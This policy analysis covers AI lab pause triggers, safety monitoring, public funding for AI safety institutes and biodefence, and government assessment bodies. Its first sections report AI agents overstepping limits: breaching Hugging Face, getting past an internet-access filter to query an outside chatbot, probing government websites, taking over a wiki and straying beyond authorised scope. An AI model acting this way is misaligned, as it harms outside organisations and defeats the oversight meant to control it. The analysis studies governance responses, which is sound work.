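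Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch OpenAI's models for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to get round safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

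The important part of the rule is that staff who are unsure have to stop by default. A busy or optimistic team therefore cannot keep a suspicious run going by failing to reach a conclusion. The rule will also cause some needless stops. Suppose OpenAI gets 200 such alerts in a month, of which two are real, and staff dismiss 180 of the false ones in time. They will then stop work 20 times, 18 of them needlessly. Managers will be under pressure to relax the rule unless the monitors produce fewer false alarms.

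OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, even when nothing goes wrong. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) also reports this figure. It is unrelated to the 20% in the Superalignment promise, which was a share of a different total. The monitoring figure is more useful because it comes with a description of what the computing power does.

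The rule came too late for the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. The company worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, four days after Hugging Face had made the breach public. A trigger cannot work if the people who are supposed to act on it learn of the event a week later.

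### Whether the pauses followed rules

OpenAI paused work several times between July and September 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the summer pauses to the Hugging Face breach and to early signs that GPT-6 Astra might be "Critical" in cybersecurity.

After the breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It later allowed some of this work to resume, one job at a time. It seems to have had no published rule requiring this.

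OpenAI's pause on 7 August has the best claim to have followed a threshold set in advance. *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level, and stopped any internal work on it that did not yet meet stronger security requirements. The threshold was already in the Preparedness Framework, whose 2025 version called for safeguards during the development of a model at that level, as well as before its release. OpenAI also acted before it had proof that the model had reached the threshold. But it wrote the detailed security requirements only at the time of the pause, so nobody could have predicted how much work would stop.

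On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some training of models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman as explaining that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities seemed to be outstripping safety. This was a statement of intent that left the company to decide when to act. OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before starting the largest run, but did not say how much. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the run began on 28 August.

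In September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India dated this to 20 September and reported that OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. The 30-minute rule could explain why OpenAI stopped the affected run, but it did not require the wider pause.

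Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI does not appear to have published a pass mark for such tests beforehand.

| When OpenAI acted | What it stopped | Rule published in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| July | Risky uses of frontier models in research clusters | none known |
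| 7 August | Work on Astra below the new security standard | yes for the threshold, no for the standard |
| August | Some training for two weeks, and the largest run | only a general intention |
| September | The affected run, then most work with the best models | possibly for the run, no for the rest |
| September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | none known |

We think rules for stopping work are necessary, even though the table shows that OpenAI mostly stopped without them. In each case the company's leaders wanted to stop, and several of the incidents had already attracted press attention or were likely to. A rule is needed for when leaders would prefer to carry on, and there was little evidence about that case in 2026. The case for discretion is stronger for July, because nobody had written a rule about hundreds of agents attacking another company during a test. Any list of triggers will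 miss something, so a laboratory needs both specific triggers and a named person who can stop work for a reason that isn't on the list.

Outsiders cannot tell who that person would be at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had dissolved the central team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this, according to ETV Bharat, and said that separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. That arrangement could work well, but it is unclear from OpenAI's public statements which of them may halt a training run.

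Companies also responded differently to similar events. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer that their models, too, had broken into outside systems. Constantin reported on 19 August that Anthropic saw no need to pause. By the end of the month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) described a halt to outside cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. A shared trigger, such as any break-in at an outside organisation during a test, would have applied to all three companies and specified what each should do.

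Such a trigger would depend on disclosure, so a company that decides which events count would also decide whether the trigger has been met. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring and that the company knew but said nothing. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident. It has since published a framework for reporting misbehaviour and a first set of six cases, while warning that these are not a full account.

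### A public threshold for pacing

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, were responding to an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" frontier development. Fist and colleagues propose that the government first specify thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would then have incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research, towards work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

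Unlike the pauses of 2026, this plan would have an outside body set the threshold before anyone reached it, and would move staff and chips to other work instead of leaving them idle. Companies should lose less by complying if they can keep using their staff and chips, so they would have less reason to argue that they had not reached the threshold.

Most of the early work would be on information. Fist and colleagues point out that the best evidence about automated research is inside the companies. They want the companies to voluntarily share more about how AI progress happens and how much of their own research they have automated. Legal duties would cover how companies manage the risks. One bill they cite, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, including incidents involving models that only their own staff use. If such a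 duty had been in force in the spring, OpenAI would have had three days to decide whether the wiki episode qualified as a serious safety incident.

The threshold will be difficult to define. Anthropic tried to define one for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Its first wording could have meant either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or only that researchers are twice as productive. If half of progress comes from researchers' work and half from additional chips, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up progress by only 50%. Anthropic chose the first, stricter meaning in April. In February, it had said that it was becoming harder to rule out that its AI had reached an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. A regulator would face the same problem with less information.

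The required shift of resources would also be hard to verify. It is a promise about inputs, like the 20% for Superalignment, and a company could meet it by relabelling existing projects. Research on finding software flaws could count as safety work or as work on a dangerous capability. The proposal would need agreed accounts of who uses the chips and for what, drawn up before the threshold is crossed to provide a baseline.

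Others reject pacing altogether. The Standard names Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among those who argued in September for continued rapid development. A more specific difficulty is that the American lead of four to seven months could disappear if American laboratories shifted their efforts for a year and Chinese ones did not. Fist and colleagues try to address this with research on verifying agreements between countries that distrust each other and efforts to extend the American lead. They also concede that badly designed regulation could do more harm than pacing does good.

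The preparation is easier to defend than the pacing. Incident reports and better data on automated research would be useful even if no government ever set a threshold, and without them nobody could tell whether a company had crossed one. The planned action still needs to specify which research a company must stop, how much of its computing power has to move and who checks. Without those details, a government would be deciding what to do after the event if a company crossed the threshold, roughly as OpenAI was in August.

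## Paying for several years of work

The hospitals' patching goal runs to the end of 2028, and some pandemic defences need eight or ten years, but legislatures mostly vote money for one year at a time. A programme with sensible goals and a capable owner can therefore stall in its second year because the money arrives late or comes with rules that forbid the next step.

### Kinds of public money

An annual appropriation lets an agency commit money during one financial year. American officials must sign their contracts by 30 September. They can pay the resulting bills for five more years, but cannot start anything new with that money. The agency can rent computing power for the year and hire permanent staff, although a new office with no established budget will often prefer short contracts because it can't promise next year's salaries.

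When Congress has not passed its regular spending bills by 1 October, the start of the financial year, it usually passes stopgap funding, known as a continuing resolution. Agencies then keep spending at roughly the previous year's rate and generally cannot begin new projects. Congress has finished all its regular spending bills on time in only four years since fiscal 1977, so an American planner should expect a stopgap.

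An office with a flat budget can manage on stopgap funding at last year's rate, but a growing one has trouble. Suppose an agency had $10 million last year and expects $30 million this year. Under a four-month stopgap it gets about $3.3 million, and then has eight months to spend the other $26.7 million. Its monthly spending has to rise fourfold at once, although recruiting one specialist may take six months. If Congress passes neither a regular bill nor a stopgap, much of the work stops, as it did for 43 days in the autumn of 2025.

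Congress can also give agencies more time to use their money. The Pentagon normally has two years to commit its research money, three years for most equipment and five for ships. Some civilian funds stay available until the agency has spent them. An agency with more time can wait for a late supplier or a better chip. But an unspent balance looks like money nobody needs, and legislators sometimes take it back.

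With an advance appropriation, the legislature votes now for money that becomes available in a later year. American veterans' hospitals get most of their budget this way, so they stay open during shutdowns.

In Britain, the Treasury sets each department's budget for several years in a spending review, although Parliament still approves the spending every year. The 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028/29 and capital budgets, which cover investment, up to 2029/30.

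| Kind of money | Hiring | Contracts | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | permanent posts, but risky for a new office | one year, with options to extend | rented by the year |
| Stopgap | mostly replacements for people who leave | generally no new projects | about last year's amount |
| Funds that last several years | fixed terms of two or three years | can survive a late supplier | can wait for better chips |
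| Advance appropriation | permanent posts | suppliers can risk building a factory | a large machine, paid for in stages |
| Spending review | permanent posts, at risk in the next review | several years, if the department agrees | a large purchase in a planned year |

Under the plans published by Britain's science and technology department, DSIT (2025), the Met Office, the national weather service, is due to get £327 million in 2026/27, £456 million in 2027/28 and £337 million in 2028/29. DSIT attributes the 2027/28 increase to a payment due on a new supercomputer. With a flat budget, the Met Office would have had to cut more than £100 million from its other work that year to make the payment.

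### AISI's settlement and the October Budget

In June 2025 the government awarded AISI £240 million, or £60 million in each of the four years from 2026/27. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes this as part of £2 billion for a wider plan to promote AI. An opinion column in Mint gives AISI's annual budget as about £66 million, which was the figure for 2025/26 alone.

DSIT says the money will "maintain current operations". At £60 million a year, it is 9% less in cash terms than AISI had in 2025/26, and with inflation at 2% the fourth year's £60 million would buy what about £57 million buys in the first. AISI could promise its staff jobs for several years, but it had no money to grow while the models it tests were improving quickly.

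The October 2026 Budget changed this. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an "additional" £120 million for AISI, but does not state the years. It does so for a smaller item, £23 million over three years for an institute that studies AI's economic effects. The period matters a good deal to AISI:

- Over the three years from 2027/28, the extra money would raise its budget to £100 million a year.
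- Over the first two of those years, it would raise the budget to £120 million a year, which would then halve in 2029/30.

In the second case, AISI should avoid hiring many permanent staff with the extra money and spend more of it on equipment and short contracts.

The trade association techUK regards the Budget's AI security and cyber money as new, but says the government repackaged the money for quantum technology. Its *Budget Bytes* counts at least £415 million for AI security, made up of £120 million for AISI, £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for the Cyber Shield and £70 million for the centre that will look for vulnerable systems. techUK had asked for more AISI funding and was pleased with the result, but it had no obvious motive to misstate which money was new.

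Professional Security also reports £154 million to strengthen cyber defences and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. The £154 million probably includes the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre, which together cost £130 million, so adding up every figure in the announcements is likely to count some of the money twice.

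The AI Biosecurity Lab gets £100 million of the biosecurity money, and the other £65 million is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to another £200 million. Most of this is credits for using their models, access to restricted models and technical help. The lab can't use model credits to pay a biologist or rent a building, and the credits' value depends on prices the two companies set, so a planner should list them separately from the £100 million in cash. The government hopes philanthropists will contribute too, but that money has yet to arrive.

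Even a four-year settlement can change. LBC's *Healey warns of more ‘hard decisions’ and departmental spending cuts* reports that departments must cut their capital budgets by 1% between 2027/28 and 2029/30 to help fill a gap in the defence plan. British accounting rules treat research spending as capital, so DSIT's research budget could be cut. If DSIT spread the cut evenly, AISI would lose about £600,000 a year, enough to employ a few researchers. The chancellor, John Healey, has also signalled further cuts at the 2027 spending review.

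Little of this money will go directly to a hospital with old equipment. James Mackay, who runs the training company MetaCompliance, pointed out to Professional Security that most of the cyber money is for national defences, while managers still have to patch their own systems. He has a commercial interest in directing attention to staff, but the PHP figures support his point about patching. In April the UK government (2026) had promised £90 million over three years for cyber resilience, including in smaller businesses. That is only £30 million a year for the whole country, but recipients know how long the funding should last.

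### American and Canadian budgets

CAISI has far less money than AISI. The Mint column puts its budget at $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's settlement before the new £120 million. In March 2024, Congress provided "up to" $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, so the parent agency was free to spend less.

If a technical specialist costs $300,000 a year with overheads, 25 of them cost $7.5 million, leaving $2.5 million for computing, contractors and everything else. CAISI may be able to borrow staff and computers from other agencies, which could give it more resources than its budget covers, though those agencies can ask for their staff back.

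Canada committed C$50 million over five years to its AI Safety Institute in its 2024 budget. That averages C$10 million a year, which in American dollars is less than the US CAISI gets. The five-year commitment still lets the institute offer a four-year research grant with some confidence, which is harder for an office that depends on each new budget vote. But the government fixed the sum in 2024, before anyone knew what it would cost to test the models of 2028.

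| Institute | Public money | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million |
| AISI, October 2026 addition | £120 million | none announced | unknown |
| CAISI (United States) | about $10 million | one year | about $10 million |
| AI Safety Institute (Canada) | C$50 million | five years | C$10 million |

The Pentagon's five-year projection gives its programmes limited certainty, because Congress is free to ignore every year after the first. Under the Constitution, only Congress can appropriate money, and one Congress cannot stop the next from reversing its decisions.

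The department changes its own plans as well. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in May 2026 (*To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026), the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said he had cut a list of 14 critical technologies to six. Chris Manning, an Army official, said a review of the Army's research had led it to move money between projects during the year, which budget officials call reprogramming. The Army then asked for about 11% more for science and technology in 2027 than it had requested for 2026, while reducing basic research. A university laboratory that had relied on the earlier projection for basic research might have hired people it could no longer pay.

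Computing power is also limited by how long it takes to get, as well as by money. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that his office, which runs AI projects for the Pentagon, had cut the time to award some contracts from years to as little as 45 days. But he mentioned waits of three to five years for new computing infrastructure. The department plans to build large computing centres on federal land and use industry's existing machines in the meantime. A testing agency that needs more computing power next year will have to rent it too, whatever kind of money it has.

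### What Project BioShield bought

Biodefence offers a test of whether a long guarantee of money produces results. After the anthrax letter attacks of 2001, American officials wanted vaccines and drugs against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks, but few companies would develop a product that only the government was likely to buy. Congress therefore set aside about $5.6 billion for the next ten years in its homeland security spending act for fiscal 2004. Officials could commit up to $3.4 billion of this in the first five years and the rest from fiscal 2009. The Project BioShield Act of July 2004 set the rules for buying.

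The idea was that companies would invest in development if they could see that money was available for the eventual purchase. They would still take the scientific risk, but would not have to predict ten separate votes in Congress.

The first big purchase failed. In November 2004 the government awarded a small Californian company, VaxGen, a contract worth $877.5 million, nearly a sixth of the fund, for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen fell behind, and the government cancelled the contract in December 2006. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in *Project BioShield* (2007) that officials had awarded the contract when the vaccine was at a very early stage, that VaxGen had accepted unrealistic risks, and that the two sides had not settled important requirements at the start.

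The government was to pay on delivery, so taxpayers lost little on the contract, but the country lost two years. Payment on delivery also partly explains the failure, because the $5.6 billion could not help a small company that would run out of cash before it had anything to deliver. In late 2006 Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to pay for late-stage development, and allowed part-payments as companies reached agreed milestones.

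The fund did better with products that were closer to completion. It bought almost 29 million doses of the existing anthrax vaccine and about 20 million doses of a smallpox vaccine that was safer for people with weak immune systems. It also paid for antibodies to treat anthrax, a botulism antitoxin, treatments for radioactive contamination and a smallpox drug. Without a guaranteed buyer, companies would probably have abandoned several of these products.

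Starting in fiscal 2009, before the fund's ten years were up, Congress moved well over $1 billion from it to other work, including BARDA's development projects, basic research and preparations for pandemic influenza. Some of these transfers were sensible, since a fund for buying finished drugs is of limited use when too few drugs are finished. But the transfers also showed companies that the guarantee was weaker than it had looked in 2004.

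After 2013, Congress went back to funding BioShield by annual votes. It authorised up to $2.8 billion for fiscal 2014 to 2018, but an authorisation is only permission to provide money later. Congress appropriated about $2.2 billion over those five years, a fifth less than the ceiling.

Since 2013, the law has also required health officials to send Congress a five-year budget for medical countermeasures. Different agencies pay for research, late-stage development, purchase and storage, so a product can fail because one agency finishes its part and the next has no money. The five-year budget lets legislators see such gaps in advance, but it provides no money and does not oblige them to fill the gaps.

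BioShield successfully paid to develop and buy a safer smallpox vaccine, but officials then failed to replace the stock on time. The vaccine also protects against mpox, a related disease that began spreading internationally in May 2022. The American stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses that month, as Joseph Goldstein of the New York Times reported in *How the U.S. Let 20 Million Monkeypox Vaccine Doses Expire* (2022). The government owned much more vaccine in Denmark, but a large part of it was still in bulk and not yet in vials.

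BioShield was also limited to buying countermeasures against threats that the Department of Homeland Security had formally declared material. That kept the spending focused, but the fund had bought nothing against coronaviruses when COVID-19 arrived. A ten-year AI fund restricted to a list of threats written in 2027 could have the same problem much sooner.

The most useful lesson for hospitals is that a government could promise now to buy replacement scanners in 2030 from manufacturers that commit to patching them for 15 years. Established manufacturers might accept payment on delivery, but a new company would need money at each milestone. The government would also have to budget for the patches after 2030, or the scanners would end up like the vaccine.

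### Two costs that move in opposite directions

Some costs of AI work rise very quickly while others fall to almost nothing, an additional problem that vaccine stockpiles largely avoid. *The Price of Progress*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues (November 2025), found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year. The cost of running the newest models on benchmarks rose three- to eighteenfold a year, as the models grew and used more computing to reason.

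Suppose a government agency has two jobs. It tests each year's best models, at a cost that starts at £1 million and triples each year. It also uses AI to search hospitals' existing software for one known type of flaw, to a fixed standard, at a cost that starts at £10 million and falls by 80% each year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the newest models | £1m | £3m | £9m | £27m | £40m |
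| Searching for the known flaw | £10m | £2m | £0.4m | £0.08m | £12.48m |
| Both | £11m | £5m | £9.4m | £27.08m | £52.48m |

If the agency puts both jobs on one budget line, its costs appear to fall by more than half in the second year. A finance official might reasonably cut the budget to £5 million and use that as the starting point for later years. By the fourth year the agency would need more than five times as much. With separate lines, the official could see in the second year that spending on testing had tripled, and cut only the money for the search.

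A flat budget also works badly if unspent money expires. With a budget equal to the average cost of £13.12 million a year, the agency would have £13.96 million left over from the first three years and be short by the same amount in the fourth. Carrying the money forward would just cover the shortfall, but if the agency had to return unspent money each September, it could pay for less than half of the final year's work, even though legislators had voted enough over the four years.

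The range for testing costs affects the total far more than the range for search costs. If the cost of the search fell tenfold a year instead of fivefold, the agency would save about £1.4 million over four years. If testing costs rose fourfold a year instead of threefold, it would need another £45 million. If they rose eighteenfold a year, the top of Gundlach and colleagues' range, testing would cost more than £6 billion over the four years, which no government would pay. The agency would have to run fewer tests or choose cheaper ones long before then.

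The agency should therefore hold a reserve almost entirely for testing. A reserve of £40 million would double the testing budget and cover growth of up to about 3.9-fold a year. Nearly all of it would go unused until the fourth year, so the money must not expire. The agency would get early warning, because at fourfold growth the second year's tests would cost £4 million instead of £3 million. Even that £1 million overrun would matter, because if fourfold growth continued, the fourth year's tests would cost £64 million instead of £27 million.

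The example applies the fivefold fall to the whole cost of the search, but Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running models, and much of an agency's budget goes on people. If £4 million of the search paid for engineers who check the results, the fourth year would cost about £4.05 million, not £0.08 million. The standard may also rise, since gangs will look for other types of flaw once this one is rare. Planners should apply the fivefold fall only to the computing part of a task that stays the same.

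The cost of testing may not triple either. At the price of a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, 100 runs would cost $16,800, a tiny fraction of AISI's budget. Building the network almost certainly cost more in staff time. Computing bills grow when testers try longer tasks, allow more tokens and repeat each test often enough to trust the result. An agency should therefore start from its own bills and record staff and computing costs separately.

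Even so, a cost that starts small but grows fast could exceed a settlement like AISI's. If AISI spent £5 million of its £60 million budget on computing for tests in 2026/27, and that spending tripled every year, it would reach £135 million in 2029/30. That is more than AISI's whole budget for the year, even if the extra £120 million raised that budget to £100 million.

### Stable money and the freedom to redirect it

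Planners who cannot predict their costs to within a factor of two have good reason to want freedom to move money. DSIT says it will shift funds between years when a project is late, reuse money that a programme cannot spend and move investment away from failing work. It also warns readers to treat its published figures as a guide. This flexibility lets the department respond when a new risk appears. AISI could benefit if testing costs jumped, or lose out if ministers became more interested in something else.

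Long commitments can also be expensive when prices are falling. Suppose an agency can rent the computing it needs for £10 million this year and expects the price to fall by 30% a year. Three one-year contracts would cost a total of £21.9 million (£10 million, £7 million and £4.9 million). A three-year contract at a 25% discount on today's price would cost £22.5 million, slightly more than renting year by year. The agency might still sign it if it feared that chips would become scarce.

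The case for a guarantee is strongest for work such as a vaccine factory, which has no value until it is complete. If the factory takes five years to build and each of the four votes after the first carries a 10% risk of cancellation, the chance of finishing is 0.9^4, or about 66%. But if the money for model testing stops after three years, officials still have three years of results.

Funding guarantees also help the agency keep people it could not easily replace. An experienced tester can move to an AI company within weeks, while the government may need most of a year to find a successor. It makes sense to give such people secure posts and to rent computing under shorter contracts.

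The remaining risk is that a government treats flexible money as spare money. BioShield's ten-year fund was an obvious source when Congress needed money for something else. A reserve for AI testing would be equally tempting in its first three years, when the agency would hardly use it. Legislators could reduce the temptation by stating in advance when the agency may draw on the reserve, such as when testing costs exceed the plan by a third in any year. They should also decide what happens to the money if costs stay low. In the example, if testing costs have only doubled each year through the third year, the agency could safely return most of the £40 million, and the health ministry could use it to replace old hospital equipment.

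## Who should make the assessment and run the programme

A government should separate the people who assess the balance between offence and defence from the people who spend the money. An official who controls a large reserve for testing AI models has a reason to conclude that testing costs are rising, and a head of hospital security has a reason to conclude that patching has improved.

### What the work needs

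The organisation that runs a programme must already control the relevant staff and budget. The health ministry should therefore run the hospitals' patching programme, and the agency that buys vaccines should run a vaccine programme. Deciding where to place the assessors is harder, because few organisations offer all five things they need: access to restricted information, independence, dedicated staff, long tenure and a reader with the power to act.

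Intelligence agencies have information about gangs and hostile states that never reaches the press, and AI companies know what their models can do before releasing them. Suppose a company tests a model three months before release, and an open-weight equivalent appears four months after release. An assessor who sees the test results has seven months to warn the hospitals, instead of the four left after release. The hospitals' own patching records matter just as much, and can be obtained without spying.

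Assessors are independent if they neither gain nor lose from the result. The US Navy had a stake in its 1974 comparison with the Soviet fleet, and it presented its own new missile too favourably. An AI company that assesses its own models has the same conflict of interest. A testing institute that relies on companies' goodwill for early access has it to a lesser degree, because it could lose early access to the next model if it writes a harsh report.

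The assessment needs its own staff, because people with other duties tend to put off a comparison that will take years. Those staff also have to stay, because they must measure the same things in the same way every year, and a newcomer who changes what counts as "patched" can create a false trend. If an office of 12 loses a third of its people each year, fewer than four of the original analysts remain after three years, compared with almost nine if it loses a tenth.

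The assessment's reader should be someone who can move money between departments. This conflicts with independence, because an office that works closely with such a powerful reader also depends on that reader's patience.

### The Office of Net Assessment

ONA met most of these needs for about four decades. CNAS traces it to a 1973 agreement between Henry Kissinger and James Schlesinger, the secretaries of state and defence. It had access to secret intelligence, bought no weapons, reported directly to the Pentagon's leaders and kept the same director, Marshall, for 42 years. He told his staff to be "relentlessly skeptical" of conventional wisdom and said their job was "to inform, not to please".

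The best example ONA's supporters offer is China. In the 1990s, when most of Washington expected China to become a responsible member of the international order, ONA's analysts concluded that China's leaders wanted the means to overturn it. CNAS calls this finding prescient, and it probably was, but the example comes from an essay that argues for saving the office. A fair judgement of ONA's record would also count the warnings that did not come true, which outsiders cannot do while many of the assessments remain secret.

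Such an office also takes a long time to prove its worth. A defence secretary in 1996 could not tell whether the analysts were far-sighted or merely pessimistic. Still, the office was cheap by the Pentagon's standards. A 2% improvement to a single $1 billion purchase would have paid for a year of its research.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment in March 2025. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth Orders Changes to Pentagon’s Office of Net Assessment* reports that he reassigned the civilian staff, sent the military staff to new posts and ended all the contracts that supported the office. A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the change would focus resources on the most pressing security challenges while maintaining accountability and efficiency.

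That explanation is too general to test, but critics had better arguments. Senator Charles Grassley had complained for years about the office's spending on outside contractors. The office had one director for 42 years, so it was hard to separate its method from his taste in questions. An assessment that takes years would also be too slow for AI.

On balance, the record supports copying ONA's independence and small staff, but not its pace or secrecy. Its closure also exposed a weakness in its design, because the official who could act on its findings could abolish it with one memo.

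The office has reportedly reopened with less money, though this is unconfirmed. A smaller budget would do less damage than a change in whom the office reports to. If the new analysts must clear their findings with the officials who buy the weapons, they will not have the freedom their predecessors had.

### The Pentagon's steering committee

Congress has since given part of this work to a committee. Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text, which lists six tasks. Three concern the Pentagon's own use of AI:

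- a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that now exist
- an analysis of how such systems would affect commanders
- a strategy for adopting and overseeing them

The committee must also forecast where the technology is heading, assess where America's adversaries are taking it, and develop ways to defend against their use of it.

The strategy has to include "measurable goals" to support decisions about programmes and budgets. On paper, then, the committee covers both sides and ties the result to budgets, a link that Weinberger's 1986 initiative failed to make routine. But it covers a contest between armed forces, so a gang that attacks a hospital, or an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in California, is at most a side issue.

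The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the steering committee, and the vice chiefs of the armed services and the chief financial officer sit on it. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* describes the members as "top brass". They have enough power that they could act on a finding the same week, but they also run the organisations that spend the money, so they would be judging their own plans.

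A committee led by Secretary Hegseth's deputy might also hesitate to contradict him. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes a January memo in which he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

The act gives the committee no dedicated staff or budget. It requires the committee to meet at least every three months, so Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it may meet only three or four times before its report is due on 31 January 2027. Four three-hour meetings would allow two hours for each task. Members would have to leave most of the analysis to subordinates, who might avoid the hard disagreements and write whatever satisfies Congress. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems, so failure isn't certain, but success would depend on a few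 members caring about the subject.

As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed or had met. This proves little, because the act doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either. Senator Jim Banks had asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. Outsiders may learn more from the report, since the Pentagon must publish everything in it except a classified annex.

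The act does not require a second report, and one report cannot establish a trend. The committee ends on 31 December 2027, 11 months after the report. If the task horizon doubled every four months, it would grow almost sevenfold in that time. Congress could ask for an update with the same measures before the committee ends.

Section 1533 of the same act, by contrast, creates a team to assess the AI models that the Pentagon uses, keeps it in place until the end of 2030 and requires it to brief Congress within 30 days of important milestones. But no assessments are due until January 2028. The section's definition of a major system excludes systems still in research and those with fewer than 500 users a year, so the team could miss the newest and most powerful ones.

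### A proposed cell and seven empty posts

A proposal for the 2027 defence act would provide some of the staff that the steering committee lacks. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Harrigan (2026) asks the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to set up a permanent cell to track the AI progress of China and other adversaries. The cell would write a classified assessment at least once a year and get timely access to reporting from the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

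Harrigan, a congressman from North Carolina, has proposed more detailed staffing rules than most. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate training in AI or equivalent experience. They would spend periods of at least 90 days in leading AI laboratories to keep their knowledge current. Every year the Pentagon would tell Congress how many posts it had filled, how long people stayed and how its pay compared with industry's.

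The cell would still produce a threat assessment. It would study rivals' programmes and the effect of American export controls on them, but the text doesn't require it to measure whether American defences are improving as fast. It would also recommend countermeasures, which Marshall left to officials. It would work for the official who leads the Pentagon's AI programmes, so it would not be independent of the people who spend the money.

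Harrigan submitted the text in June 2026. In July, Basumallik and colleagues reported that drafts of the 2027 act contained provisions on adversaries' AI, but these may not include Harrigan's. Passing the text would not set a budget or a number of posts.

The duty to report vacancies would be worth adopting even without the cell. In 2022 the Pentagon gave one of its offices the job of overseeing the military's responsible use of AI. The Government Accountability Office found that by February 2026 that office had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

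The finding shows the risk of judging an institution by its charter. An office modelled on ONA, with 12 posts, would have three or four people to cover cyberattacks, biology and loss of control if it filled the same share of its posts. Congress should count the filled posts each year, because an office with three staff can stay open without getting its work done.

### The Super Intelligence Force

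The Pentagon cannot assess all of these contests on its own, because other agencies are responsible for hospitals, vaccines and AI companies. A June 2026 White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, stated that the security questions raised by advanced AI require coordinated action across government. In October President Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate that action.

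Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he is a lawyer and former financial regulator who has worked on cybersecurity, not an AI researcher. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists the vice president and the defence secretary among the members. The Force therefore has access to secret intelligence, and its readers are powerful.

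The Force's main constraint is time. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The shortest estimates of the diffusion lag are also about 120 days, so some of the closed models that the Force examined in October may have open-weight equivalents by the time it reports. The charter allows the Force to extend the period or transfer the work to a permanent agency.

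The Force has asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". These correspond closely to the three contests that a government most needs to assess. If the council measured the defenders in each area as well as the dangers, its report could be the first public net assessment of AI by a government.

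There are reasons to doubt that it will. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the council, also takes part in the Force, so the reviewers are not fully separate from the people who commissioned the review. Trump has also settled part of the question in advance by instructing the Force to keep America in the lead, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". Hindustan Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Force will leave industry with the main responsibility for managing AI risks. An adviser who concluded that the companies were managing those risks badly would have to challenge this arrangement as well as the companies.

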